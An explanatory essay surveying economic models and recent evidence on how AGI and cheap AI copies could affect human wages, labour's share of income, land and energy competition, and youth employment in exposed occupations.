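One of Caplan's main objections, in a critique on Econlib, is to Hanson's forecast that an economy of emulations would double every month. Caplan expects zoning, scarce natural resources and any job that emulations do badly to slow growth, and says he would be amazed if emulations even doubled the growth rate. Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em* on Overcoming Bias that the same reasoning would have ruled out farming and industry, which arrived despite such obstacles.

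This disagreement matters for wages because slow growth in hardware would keep hardware rents high, which would keep human pay high too. Caplan seems right that there is little evidence for monthly doubling, but wages can fall without it. In Hanson's growth model, wages halve every two years even though output takes 18 months to double.

Caplan also thinks employers would copy the most docile, "robot-like" people and keep the copies as slaves. In a later post (Econlib, 2016), he argues that employers have a selfish reason to treat workers better only when they don't know what the workers can do. An owner could find that out by testing a few dozen copies under extreme threats, then apply the result to all the others.

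Hanson answers that threats of pain work only for routine physical labour, and that today's most productive people are nothing like robots. Caplan sampled pages from half the book and judged 80% of the claims on them wrong. Hanson counted Caplan's disagreements in Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Audits Age of Em* and found that they covered 63% of the claims, or 31% excluding those about docility. Hanson then read the research on the economics of slavery and reported in Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Debate Status* that he still saw no reason to expect all emulations to be slaves.

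Whether the copies are enslaved or free makes little difference to a person competing with them. An enslaved copy needs the same hardware as a free one, so when wages are close to the cost of that hardware, an owner gains little by withholding wages. Current AI models receive no wages, and their owners' costs are still mostly hardware.

### How Restrepo values a worker

Restrepo asks what happens in the long run if AGI arrives and the world's compute keeps growing without limit. He discloses that he has been on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025. Readers can check his derivations, so this connection matters mainly for his choice of assumptions.

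Restrepo divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work is work the economy needs more and more of to keep growing. If the amount stopped rising, either growth would stop or the value of an extra hour of this work would rise without limit. His examples include producing energy, growing food, logistics and science. Supplementary work is work the economy can keep growing without expanding, and its price stays limited even if the amount is fixed. He suggests crafts, hospitality and perhaps academic economics as examples.

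Firms would eventually use compute for all bottleneck work. If only people did some part of it, that part would limit output everywhere else, and its price would rise until automating it became profitable. People might keep doing supplementary work.

To find what people would earn, Restrepo calculates how much compute each person's work saves. Suppose it takes one unit of compute to replace a bookkeeper and ten to replace a plumber, including the compute that controls the robot. Someone who can do either job saves more compute as a plumber, so their compute-equivalent is ten units.

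In the simplest case, all work is bottleneck work and compute already does some of every job. The result then follows in three steps:

1. When the plumber works, ten units of compute become free for other jobs. The economy can therefore produce as much as if it had ten more units.
2. Everyone else also takes the job that frees the most compute. The economy's effective compute is Q, its actual total, plus everyone's compute-equivalents.
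3. Restrepo assumes that doubling every kind of work doubles output. Twice as much effective compute can do twice as much of everything, so output is proportional to it:

Y = A × (Q + sum of compute-equivalents)

A is the output from one more unit of compute. The plumber adds 10 × A to output, so employers competing to hire the plumber pay a wage of 10 × A. Before AGI, better computers could make a plumber more valuable. But in this equation compute and people add together, so doubling Q doubles the income from compute and leaves the plumber's wage unchanged.

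People who do supplementary work earn less than A times their compute-equivalent. If they charged more, employers would use compute instead.

Current hardware costs give a rough estimate of this limit in dollars. For the data centre that serves Anthropic, electricity and the capital cost spread over five years come to about $1.27 an hour for the computing power of one H100 chip, roughly 10^15 operations a second. The wage limit is then $1.27 an hour if replacing a worker takes 10^15 operations a second, $12.70 if it takes 10^16, and $1,270 if it takes 10^18. Restrepo's figures for the human brain run from 10^15 to 10^18, a range too wide to show whether such a wage would buy enough food for a person.

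### Higher average wages, but a vanishing share

Wages in Restrepo's model stay above zero because compute is always limited, so a person who saves some of it is worth paying. He also shows that average wages would be at least as high as in an economy without AGI or compute. Suppose 1% of workers, with a typical mix of skills, moved to a zone without AI and produced what they would have produced before AI. Output in the rest of the economy would fall by the amount they had been paid. If they produced more than that in the zone, the move would increase total output, and in a competitive economy it would already have happened. Their average wage in the economy with AI must therefore be at least as high as it was before AI.

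Labour's share of income still falls towards zero, because the income from compute keeps growing and wages don't. The largest share that workers can receive is

sum of compute-equivalents / (Q + sum of compute-equivalents)

With 8 billion people at 10^15 operations per second each, the sum is 8 × 10^24.

| Total compute Q, operations per second | Labour's maximum share of income |
|---|---|
| 10^21 | 99.99% |
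| 8 × 10^24 | 50% |
| 10^28 | 0.08% |

Restrepo uses 10^21 operations a second for today's total compute, based on an estimate from 2023. Ten million H100s, roughly where *AI 2027*'s forecast starts, already supply about 10^22. If compute kept growing 3.3-fold a year from there, it would pass the 50% row in less than six years and the last row in less than twelve. If replacing a person took 10^18 operations a second, workers could still receive up to 44% in the last row. The table applies only if AI can do all bottleneck work, and no amount of hardware guarantees that it can.

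Hanson expects wages to take a growing share of world income in an economy of emulations. His prediction is compatible with Restrepo's because he includes the wages of emulations, while Restrepo counts only people's.

Individual workers could still lose much of their income during the transition. If compute is the main limit on automation, firms automate each worker's tasks gradually, starting with those that need the least compute, and total wages rise smoothly. If compute is plentiful and the main limit is a lack of good enough algorithms, firms automate a task as soon as AI can do it. A worker who earned $60 an hour because nobody else could do the job might then see their wage drop to $12.70 overnight.

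### Four objections to Restrepo's model

At the same conference, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, praised Restrepo's approach but questioned several of his assumptions.

Restrepo's result holds only if doubling compute and labour doubles output. Output won't double if production also needs scarce inputs such as land or rare minerals. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* explains how such limits would reduce pay. Suppose land contributes a tenth of output, and copies and equipment both multiply a hundredfold. Wages then fall by 37% if technology stays the same, and technology would have to raise output by 58% to prevent any fall.

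Restrepo accepts that a zone without AI would have to compete for land, so his guarantee about wages no longer holds. He replies that AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy, and that wages and land rents together would still rise. That helps a worker who owns land, but a tenant could be worse off.

According to Epoch AI's essay, innovation will probably keep wages up for some years, perhaps long after AGI is in wide use. The essay argues that this probably won't last, because even 1% annual productivity growth would multiply productivity by about 10^129 over 30,000 years, which seems physically impossible. Its guess is a one in three chance that wages fall below human subsistence within 20 years and a two in three chance within 100.

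Thompson and colleagues point out that compute can't replace an athlete, since human effort is a large part of what fans pay to see. As people get richer, they also spend a larger share of their income on services such as health care, education and entertainment. If some of that spending is specifically for human work, wages could rise without being capped as they are in Restrepo's model.

Restrepo argues that enough computing power can make up for a missing human touch. Few parents would refuse a far better diagnosis for a sick child because a machine made it. The argument seems persuasive for medicine but much less so for sport. Hanson's 5% example shows that even a small part of the economy could support rising wages if its share of income held steady. Neither economist's model can predict how large that part would be.

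Restrepo assumes that compute keeps growing, whatever it costs to build. Thompson and colleagues note that yearly gains in ordinary processor performance fell from 52% in 1994–2003 to 4% in 2015–2018. They also cite Svanberg and colleagues' computer vision study, which found that people would remain cheaper for some tasks for decades, even if automation costs halved every year.

AI chips haven't slowed in that way, and the costs in the vision study apply less to general models that many firms share. The objection still matters for timing, because the labour share reaches zero only if somebody keeps paying for more hardware.

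Restrepo compares full automation with an economy that has no compute. Today's workers already use computers, and their wages reflect the benefit. Thompson and colleagues therefore think it is unclear whether workers would gain from moving from partial to full automation. They cite Autor and Thompson, who found that wages fall when automation mainly takes over the most expert parts of a job.

### The race between automation and capital

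*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) shows why that last objection is so important. In its model, every product requires many tasks that complement one another. Machines or people can do the automated tasks, but only people can do the rest.

Let f be the share of tasks that machines can do, and let K be the number of machines per worker, each able to do as much as one person on an automated task. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can take another's place, from zero for fixed proportions to infinity for perfect replacements. If the elasticity between tasks is one half, the model gives, for each worker,

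Y = 1 / (f² / K + (1 − f)²)

wage = (1 − f)² × Y²

These formulas hold when K is more than f / (1 − f). With fewer machines than that, people also have to do some of the automated tasks, and they earn only what a machine earns, which is 1 in these units.

| Tasks machines can do | Machines per worker | Output per worker | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
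| 50% | 10 | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% |
| 70% | 10 | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% |
| 90% | 10 | 11.0 | 1.2 | 11% |
| 95% | 10 | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |
| 95% | 100 | 87 | 18.8 | 22% |
| 100% | 100 | 101 | 1.0 | 1% |

With ten machines per worker, wages rise until machines can do about 70% of tasks, then fall. When machines can do 95% of tasks, going from 10 to 100 machines per worker raises the wage from 1 to 18.8, because only people can do the remaining 5%. When machines can do every task, the wage drops back to 1.

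That equals the wage with no automation, so Restrepo's guarantee holds. But a worker who earned 18.8 just before the last tasks were automated would lose 95% of it. Wages could therefore stay above what they would be in an economy without compute and still fall far below today's.

Korinek and Suh simulate four paths. In the first, business as usual, automation continues at a steady pace but difficult tasks never run out, and wages rise indefinitely. In the second and third, machines can do every task within 20 years and within five years, respectively. Output grows up to ten times as fast as in the first path, but wages collapse as full automation approaches. In the fourth, AI quickly automates many office jobs but leaves a long list of harder tasks. Wages collapse at first, then recover once enough capital accumulates to make the remaining human work scarce again.

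These paths depend on what else changes. Scarce natural resources worsen the outlook for wages, while automating research raises the return to every input, including labour. If society reserves enough jobs for people, such as judges and priests, wages can keep growing even when machines could do everything. Slowing automation can also raise wages, but society gives up a growing share of output. In a version of Korinek and Suh's model where AI can replace some workers more easily than others, a shrinking group of superstars earns more and more while most workers' pay falls.

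### Separate thresholds for wages and the labour share

Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, works out how easily AI must replace people before more of it hurts them. In this model, AI and human labour combine into one input, which then works with physical capital such as buildings and machinery. For a 1% increase in AI,

percentage change in wage = (1 − α − ρ) × s

percentage change in labour share = −ρ × s

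Here α is physical capital's share of income, 0.33, and s is AI's share of the combined input, 0.206. The parameter ρ is 1 − 1/σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution between AI and people. More AI lowers the labour share if σ is above 1, but it lowers the wage only if σ is above 1/α, or about 3.03. The table shows the effect of 10% more AI, with s held constant.

| Elasticity between AI and people | Change in wage | Change in labour share |
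|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.4% | None |
| 2, Yango's main case | +0.35% | −1.0% |
| 3.03 | None | −1.4% |
| Infinite, perfect replacement | −0.7% | −2.1% |

Between the two thresholds, workers earn more, but the total grows faster than their pay, so their share of it shrinks. Yango considers this the realistic range for AI and notes that past estimates for labour and capital run from about 0.4 to 1.3. Those estimates come from machines that could do only some of a worker's tasks. They help in judging current AI, but a copy that can do any job equally well belongs in the last row by definition.

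The table also holds physical capital, such as buildings and machinery, fixed. With perfect replacement, wages would fall by 78% if copies made the total supply of labour a hundred times larger. If physical capital also grew a hundredfold, wages wouldn't change. Trammell and Korinek survey models of this kind and conclude that full automation would reduce labour's share of income but could raise or lower wages, depending partly on natural resources and on which inputs new technology makes more productive.

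## Testing the argument that comparative advantage protects people

In Restrepo's model, people still have work after AGI because their work saves scarce compute. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics blogger Noah Smith (2024) draws a much more hopeful conclusion from the same scarcity. He accepts that AI may become better than people at every job, but argues that most people could still have well-paid work, much of it similar to what they do now.

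Smith relies on comparative advantage, the principle that a party can gain from trade by doing what it is least bad at, even if the other party is better at everything. A venture capitalist who types faster than any secretary still hires one, because typing would take time away from deals. Smith applies this reasoning to compute. Suppose an AI doctor produces $1,000 of value in an hour's appointment and a human doctor produces $200. If the same compute could produce $2,000 by doing electrical engineering, using it for the appointment gives up $1,000 of value, so the AI should do the engineering and the human doctor should see the patient.

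Readers told Smith that he had underestimated how cheap compute would become. He answered that the argument holds however much AI there is. In his view, more AI makes society richer, and richer people want more of what AI does best, so compute always has a more valuable use than the jobs left to people. If income per person reached $10 million, he writes, rich people would readily pay $300 for a haircut or $2,000 for a doctor's appointment.

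### What an hour of care is worth

Suppose there are only two jobs, coding and care. In an hour, a unit of compute can produce 100 units of code or 10 units of care, and a person can produce one unit of either. Moving compute from coding to care gives up 10 units of code for each unit of care, while a person who switches gives up only one. People should therefore do care, and as long as AI does some of both jobs, an hour of human care trades for 10 units of code.

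A person working alone for eight hours could make four units of each. By spending all eight hours on care and selling half of it, the same person ends the day with four units of care and 40 of code. The gain depends on how AI improves:

| Change in AI | Code per unit of compute | Care per unit of compute | Value of an hour of human care, in code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| A thousand times as many copies | 100 | 10 | 10 |
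| Ten times better at both jobs | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| Ten times better at care only | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| Ten times better at code only | 1,000 | 10 | 100 |

Smith is right that extra copies don't weaken the argument, since every copy has the same tradeoff between code and care. Equal improvement in both jobs doesn't weaken it either. But if AI becomes ten times better at care alone, the value of an hour of the person's care falls from 10 units of code to 1, which the person could have made in that hour without trading.

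The last row shows that people gain when AI gets better at the job they don't do. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) similarly argues that if AI is going to beat people at a task, they should hope it wins by a wide margin, because its output then becomes very cheap.

So a lot depends on how much AI improves at the work where people are least far behind, which is now mostly physical. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) argues that walking, seeing and handling objects may take so much compute that people keep this work for a long time, or permanently if compute stops growing. A breakthrough in robotics would put many workers in the fourth row.

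### Why AI would do both jobs

Smith's example leaves all the engineering to AI and the appointment to a person. Restrepo points out that trade theory, which dates back to David Ricardo in 1817, doesn't require such a complete split. In Ricardo's example of two countries and two goods, at least one country specialises. If the other is large enough, it makes both goods and sets their relative price.

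AI would be the large country. If AI copies wrote only code while a fixed number of people provided all the care, code would become plentiful and care would stay scarce. Owners of compute would then earn more by using some of it to provide care.

When AI produces both code and care, care sells for 10 units of code, the highest price people can get for providing it. If AI made only code, the price would lie between 1 and 10, because at any higher price AI would switch to care. When a richer society wants more care, compute moves into care until the price is back at 10. Rising demand alone therefore can't explain Smith's $2,000 appointment. There must also be some reason for AI to stay out of medicine.

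People can also keep their jobs but earn less. In one simulation in *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), the arrival of AI cuts specialists' wages from 4.15 to 2.90 and coordinators' wages from 2.41 to 1.30, without reducing employment. In that model, people stay employable only while their pay covers what they could get elsewhere.

*I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a reply to Smith, objects that comparative advantage rests on simplifying assumptions that break down with strong AI, such as that people and AI can trade at no cost. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) proves that AI may take over a step in which people have the comparative advantage because AI does the steps on either side. Suppose a person can do the middle step of a job in five minutes, and having AI do it costs as much as eight minutes of that person's time. If handing the work over and back takes another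 six minutes, the firm should leave the step to AI.

Patel expects this problem to grow as firms organise production around copies that think thousands of times faster than people and communicate in a form people can't read. In the same June 2026 interview, Trammell added that one slow or unreliable human step could lower the quality of the whole product. These problems would matter most inside automated firms and would hardly affect a hairdresser who works alone.

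### The comparison with horses

Horses must have had a comparative advantage in something when motor vehicles arrived, yet their numbers collapsed. Smith argues that this happened because horses needed urban land for stables and a lot of human time, and people found more profitable uses for both.

Defenders of the optimistic view reply that engines were nearly perfect substitutes for horses, while AI is not a perfect substitute for people. With perfect substitutes, one engine replaces the same number of horses in every task. If it replaces 100 horses at both hauling and ploughing, a horse has nothing to specialise in, like the person in the table's fourth row. But an AI system might replace 1,000 programmers and only two economists, in which case people could specialise in economics. Unlike horses, people can also learn to use new machines, own them and decide what to buy with the proceeds.

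The reply shows that people are better placed than horses were, but not that they are safe. Horses weren't perfect substitutes for engines either, since they could graze, heal and find their own way home. But factories made engines so quickly and cheaply that these advantages rarely justified the cost of keeping a horse. Imperfect substitution means people can still sell their work, but they have to earn more from it than they need to live on.

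### When people and data centres need the same resources

In the Epoch AI essay *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Matthew Barnett accepts that people will have a comparative advantage in something, but notes that their wages could still be too low to buy food. If all workers were human, starvation would shrink the workforce until wages recovered, but with AI copies in the workforce, wages could stay that low.

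The code-and-care example can also include land. A person who does eight hours of care a day earns 80 units of code. Suppose growing that person's food takes one plot of land, which could instead hold the solar panels for one unit of compute. That compute makes 2,400 units of code a day. If chips and other costs use up 2,350 of them, the operator can pay at most 50 for a day's use of the plot. The person can pay more, so the land grows food.

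Suppose AI becomes ten times better at both jobs. The compute now makes 24,000 units of code a day. Even if all its other costs, measured in code, rise tenfold, the operator has 500 units left to pay for the plot. An hour of care is still worth 10 units of code, so the person still earns 80 and can no longer afford the land. The person is still better off trading than working alone, but goes hungry. Growing food at home doesn't help, because it takes the same plot. Someone who already owns a plot is safe, and could become rich by buying a second one early.

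Land prices would rise this far only if data centres and their power supply had used up the spare land. Electricity could become scarce much sooner. Suppose an hour of computing on one AI chip costs $1.20 in capital and uses 1.5 kilowatt-hours of electricity. If the operator sold that hour for $3, it could pay up to $1.20 per kilowatt-hour without losing money. A household using 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year would pay $12,000 at that price, compared with $800 at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. New power stations would normally keep the price far below this limit, unless permits, equipment or sites ran out.

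Markets have sometimes directed basic resources away from people who needed them. Smith mentions farms that take most of the Colorado River's water while nearby households run short, and cash crops that probably worsened a famine in India that killed millions in the late 1800s. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) cites the role of biofuels in more recent famines. Korinek and Stiglitz's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (2017) derives the general result that once machines can replace workers and land becomes the limit on growth, wages fall and landowners take the gains.

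Trammell replies on the Effective Altruism Forum that this force looks weak at present, because only a small share of output goes to paying for natural resources. He argues that a robot that does a person's job for a kilowatt-hour of electricity doesn't by itself lower that person's pay. If a kilowatt-hour can produce that much, its price rises and the power station's owner gets rich. Barnett commented that he and Trammell had set out almost the same conditions for falling wages, but that he thinks those conditions are more likely than Trammell does. They disagree partly about timing, since Trammell's estimate applies to an economy not too different from today's and Barnett is most pessimistic about the long run.

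Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, shows that cheaper automated goods don't always raise land prices. In an example economy with 10 units of resources, people spend whatever they have left after buying automated goods on land. If automated goods use 4 units, people spend 6 on land. If better AI cuts that use to 2, spending on land rises to 8. But if people want so many more of the cheaper goods that making them uses 7 units, spending on land falls to 3. However, the model doesn't answer Barnett's argument, because in it people bid only against one another and data centres need no land.

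Trammell also describes a way for wages to fall without a shortage of land. Workers need tools, buildings and vehicles, and investors choose between these and machines that work alone. Suppose capital has its usual exponent of one third in the production function, and machines working alone become 100 times more productive while technology that helps workers does not improve. Investors then move their money until each worker has a thousandth of the equipment they had before, and wages fall by 90%. If the two kinds of technology improve at the same rate, wages rise. The shift of investment away from workers seems a more immediate danger than the loss of farmland, since money can move between investments within a few years.

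As Caplan argued, low wages wouldn't necessarily make people poor. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) also expect most people to live far better on income from investments and other sources. All three work at Mechanize, a company that aims to automate jobs, so they have a commercial interest in that conclusion.

### Whether compute stays scarce

Smith's argument requires every unit of compute to have another valuable use. If some compute sits idle, running an AI doctor on it costs only the electricity, and employing a human doctor instead doesn't free up compute that anyone needs.

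Garicano (2025), in *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, works out when that could happen. Suppose a task is worth $100 when solved and AI solves 80% of such tasks, so handing one to AI is worth $80 on average. Somebody first has to turn a vague need into a task AI can attempt by specifying it, supplying data and arranging a way to check the result. If this costs $30, entrepreneurs keep creating tasks until they have used up the spare compute, which then earns $50 a task. People are still worth hiring because their work saves compute. If preparing a task instead costs $90, nobody creates new ones. Compute sits idle, its price falls to zero, and everyone less capable than AI is out of work.

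Garicano concludes that AI will replace people as machines replaced horses only if AI can work without a person, there is more compute than tasks for it, and new tasks cost too much to create. If every task still needs a person somewhere, cheap compute instead sends all the income to labour.

A resource can become cheap faster than people find uses for it, as ordinary computing did. Trammell describes Moore's law, the long trend towards cheaper computing, as the value of computation halving every 18 months. AI may have reversed this trend for now. Patel notes that renting an H100 chip cost more in mid-2026 than three years earlier, even though newer chips were much better, because smarter models had made each hour on the chip more valuable.

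Econlib argued in May 2026 that physics will keep compute scarce. It estimates that chips can become only about 140 times denser before their components reach the size of an atom, while the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell 280-fold between 2022 and 2024. But much of the recent fall in the cost of AI came from better algorithms, which the size of atoms doesn't limit. Smith instead attributes continued scarcity to the cost of a chip factory, which doubles about every four years. If chips stay expensive to make, their owners will also have less money to bid for land and power.

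When Smith republished his essay in 2026, he put more emphasis on policy. He wrote that the real danger is AI taking the land and energy that people need, and that his argument can be read as a case for limiting data centres. He means laws that reserve enough land and energy for people, though perhaps not the hard cap that Senator Bernie Sanders wants. Governments could also tax the owners of AI. In the code-and-care example, a law that reserved the plot for food would solve the problem completely, though less code would be produced.

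Smith thinks most governments would act if lives were at stake. His own example from India is less reassuring, because the people who starved there lived under colonial rule and couldn't vote their government out.

### Work that people want from people

Customers might also want some work specifically because a person does it. In the code-and-care example, human care would then be a separate product that AI can't supply, and the ceiling of 10 units of code would disappear. In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas expects spending to move towards such work, which he calls the relational sector. He includes teaching, nursing, therapy, childcare, hospitality and live performance, and notes that these kinds of services already employ nearly 50 million Americans.

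Imas, who works at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, bases this on past changes in spending. About 40% of American workers farmed in 1900 and fewer than 2% do now, because food became cheap and people spent the savings on other things. He cites an estimate that rising incomes explain more than 75% of such shifts between sectors, and that changes in relative prices explain the rest. The richest fifth of American households spend 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, but the gap is much larger for things like restaurant meals, entertainment and education.

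In an experiment by Imas and Graelin Mandel, people bid for art prints that were either unique or one of many copies. Being unique raised the value of a human-made print by 44% and of an AI-made print by only 21%. Imas thinks people see anything made with AI as easy to reproduce. Results for art prints may not apply to jobs such as nursing, however, and he says economists lack data on how much extra people would pay to keep a person in most jobs.

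Trammell objects that Imas compares rich and poor people who can buy the same things. Societies have become hundreds of times richer since the Dark Ages, and the rich have always spent more than the poor on human performers. Yet the share of spending that goes to performers is still close to zero, because people kept inventing other things to buy, a process AI would speed up. Imas accepts that labour's share of income may fall, and claims only that a substantial amount of human work will remain.

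If the economy grows a lot, total pay for human work could stay at its present level even if its share of income falls sharply. Wages are about 60% of income today, so in an economy ten times as large, 6% would be enough. But the owners of AI may invest most of their income instead of spending it. Patel points out that most of Mark Zuckerberg's wealth stays invested in Meta, which uses money to build data centres. If 80% of all income went into investment like that, people would have to spend 30% of the rest on human work to reach the 6%. Automated firms wouldn't add to this demand, because they would have no reason to prefer work done by people.

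The work would also have to employ nearly everyone. The sectors Imas lists employ roughly three in ten American workers. If the other seven in ten moved into them and total spending on those services stayed the same, average pay there would fall by about 70%.

Finally, AI might learn to provide what people value in human company. A patient who prefers a human therapist today may change their mind after a year with an AI therapist that is always available and remembers everything. Imas replies that evolution favours people who want human company, since they are more likely to find a partner and have children. But such selection takes many generations, so it can't protect the wages of anyone working now. Sport looks safer from imitation by AI.

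## Checking the predictions against jobs and pay so far

If cheap copies of AI systems compete with people, the effects should appear in a rough order. Pay for tasks that AI can already do well should fall towards the price of having AI do them. Employment should fall first in work that people deliver by computer, because a copy can deliver it the same way. Total employment and average pay should hardly change until AI can do most of a job, since employers still need somebody to do the rest.

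So steady totals are weak evidence against the argument at this stage. Data on particular groups are more useful, and so far they fit the prediction about employment better than the one about pay.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP to follow a fixed set of American firms from January 2021 to June 2026. Together, the firms had 3.5 to 5 million employees in any month. The paper ranks occupations by AI exposure, an estimate of how many of an occupation's tasks a language model could take over or speed up, and divides them into five groups.

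Between ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three:

0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81

Young people's employment in exposed jobs was 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace. The gap had been 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

Total employment at these firms rose 6%, and even the most exposed group of occupations grew 4%. But a real effect on young workers could easily be missed in these totals. People aged 22 to 25 are less than a tenth of the sample, and 57% of them worked in the two most exposed groups, so a 19% shortfall among those workers amounts to only about 1% of all jobs.

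Employers hired fewer young people but did not dismiss more of them. Young people's employment fell most in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to Anthropic's Claude, and was flat or rising where people mostly use it to help with their own work. The copying argument predicts this difference, because only handing tasks over replaces anyone.

Pay is harder to reconcile with the argument. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay between jobs more and less exposed to AI, and no obvious link between exposure and young recruits' starting pay. Wages may adjust slowly, and the records leave out bonuses and overtime. An employer who can get a task done for $5 may also never advertise the job, rather than offer a graduate a lower salary. But that explanation could fit almost any wage figure, so the current pay data should count somewhat against the argument.

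The effect may also remain limited to young workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces knowledge taught in classrooms and textbooks more easily than knowledge gained through experience. If so, older workers could be safe for some time. But firms also find it easier to stop hiring than to dismiss people. If that explains why the effect has fallen on the young, older workers may be affected later.

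### How much of the gap AI explains

Interest rates began rising in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT, and technology firms had hired heavily during the pandemic. Either could have reduced hiring in exposed jobs even if AI had no effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested these explanations by comparing the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, where young people's employment growth differed by 18 percentage points. The difference barely changed when they accounted for sensitivity to interest rates or when they excluded computer occupations.

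Allowing for education halved the estimate to 9 points. Jobs exposed to AI employ more graduates, and something other than AI may have hurt graduates, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic. But if AI replaces what graduates learn, this adjustment removes part of AI's own effect. The right figure could lie anywhere between the adjusted and unadjusted estimates.

Employment in the exposed jobs had also boomed before it fell. Relative to the least exposed jobs, it rose about 13 points above its 2018–2019 level by mid-2020 and has since fallen about 30 points. About 13 points of that fall only reversed the boom, and that reversal was complete by November 2022.

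The strongest reason for doubt comes from the government's American Community Survey. From 2022 to 2024, it shows a gap of only 2.2 points between the most and least exposed young workers, with a margin of error that includes zero, while the payroll data show a gap of 13.2 points. The payroll figure probably overstates the national effect, because ADP's clients in the sample are larger than typical firms and more of their jobs are exposed. However, the survey comparison leaves out the last year and a half, when the payroll gap continued to widen.

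Exposure scores are also limited because they estimate what AI could do in an occupation, not whether employers use it. Researchers can instead compare firms by actual use, but firms that adopt AI may differ in other ways. In a survey discussed by the Banque de France (2026), manufacturing and service firms that used AI more intensively expected faster employment growth. AI may be helping these firms grow, or firms that are already growing may buy more new tools.

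Company statements about layoffs are even worse evidence. A firm that lost customers or hired too many people would rather tell investors that AI has made it efficient. DG Trésor, the French Treasury's economics department, notes that firms sometimes cite AI adoption to hide other reasons for layoffs.

### Why France and Canada look different

The pattern in France resembles the American one. Banque de France's *Generative AI*, published in October 2026, reports that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations than in others since late 2022. Fewer contracts are ending too, and firms that use AI intensively have about the same total employment as other firms.

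In Canada, AI doesn't appear to be the main cause of the fall in youth hiring. CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026) describes a Statistics Canada study of labour force surveys from January 2006 to August 2026. The study compared hiring in the six months before November 2022 with the six months before August 2026. For workers aged 15 to 29, the hiring rate fell from 4% to 3.3% in jobs with low exposure to AI, but only from 3.2% to 3% in the jobs where AI could most easily replace people. If AI were the main cause, hiring should have fallen more in the second group.

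| Study | Young workers | Result for the young | Result for all workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues, United States | Aged 22 to 25 | Employment 19% lower in exposed jobs | No widespread job losses |
| Banque de France, France | Hired on permanent contracts | Hiring fell more in exposed jobs | Similar headcount at heavy AI users and other firms |
| Statistics Canada, reported by CityNews | Aged 15 to 29 | Hiring fell less in jobs open to replacement | No broad evidence of less hiring or more exits |

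Part of the disagreement comes from the different age groups. The American effect is much weaker among 26- to 30-year-olds, so a group aged 15 to 29 dilutes it. That group also includes many teenagers who work in shops and restaurants. The measures differ too. Statistics Canada looked at the rate of hiring, while the American 19% is a difference in the number of people employed, which can build up over several years of slightly lower hiring.

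The less exposed jobs also had a bad few years in Canada. Tahsin Mehdi, one of the study's authors, mentions American tariffs, changes in immigration and rapid population growth. If those forces hit low-exposure jobs hardest, they could hide an effect of AI on the more exposed jobs. Hiring in coding-intensive jobs did fall, from 2.5% to 1.9%. But it had been above 5% around 2020 and 2021, and Mehdi thinks firms may have hired too many people then.

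Small samples can also hide an effect. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated their analysis with the monthly American labour survey, the results were very noisy because the survey samples few people of a given age in any one occupation. A Canadian survey could miss a moderate effect for the same reason.

SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, reports that other researchers have found similar falls in hiring of young workers in AI-exposed jobs in the United States and Britain. AI probably explains some of the American gap, but the Canadian result makes it hard to claim a general effect across rich countries.

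Large effects on headcount would be surprising this early. Genre and Parpais (2026) surveyed about 7,000 French firms and found that two thirds of those with 20 or more employees used generative AI, mainly in support functions. Only 31% of the firms using it had seen productivity gains. But firms expected a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years.

### Writing, translation and code sold by the piece

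Freelance markets are a more direct test of the argument. A client who wants a product description buys finished text, so they can switch to AI by not posting the job.

*Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026) tracks 49,610 freelancers on the marketplace Upwork across 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. After ChatGPT's launch, contracts for translation, the work most exposed to AI, fell 7.0% relative to work with no exposure. Over the last four quarters, the relative fall was 9.6%. The data exclude freelancers who had closed their accounts, so the true decline may be larger.

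Raw counts of job posts show much larger declines. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), an article from the Chinese business press, cites the data company Vollna's count of 2.2 million Upwork posts in 2025. Writing posts fell 32%, IT and networking 27% and translation 20%. But 11 of the 12 main categories shrank, and translation shrank less than IT despite being more exposed to AI, so much of the decline may have had other causes. Siddiq and Zhang's smaller figures are a better guide to AI's effect because they exclude changes that affected all categories equally.

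*The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) reports that content-writing posts on Upwork fell more than twice as fast as all posts on the site between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2025. Writing's share of posts then fell by another 0.57 percentage points in a year, to about 1.3%, a loss of almost a third.

Chin and colleagues work at OpenAI and Upwork, which both benefit if freelancers seem to have a future alongside AI. They compared 63 kinds of freelance work with what people do in ChatGPT. In 43 of them, the pattern fitted AI replacing freelancers, because work that was relatively common in ChatGPT lost share on Upwork or work that was relatively rare there gained it. The other 20 showed the opposite pattern. Within coding, web development lost 2 points of share in the latest year, while mobile development gained 2.3.

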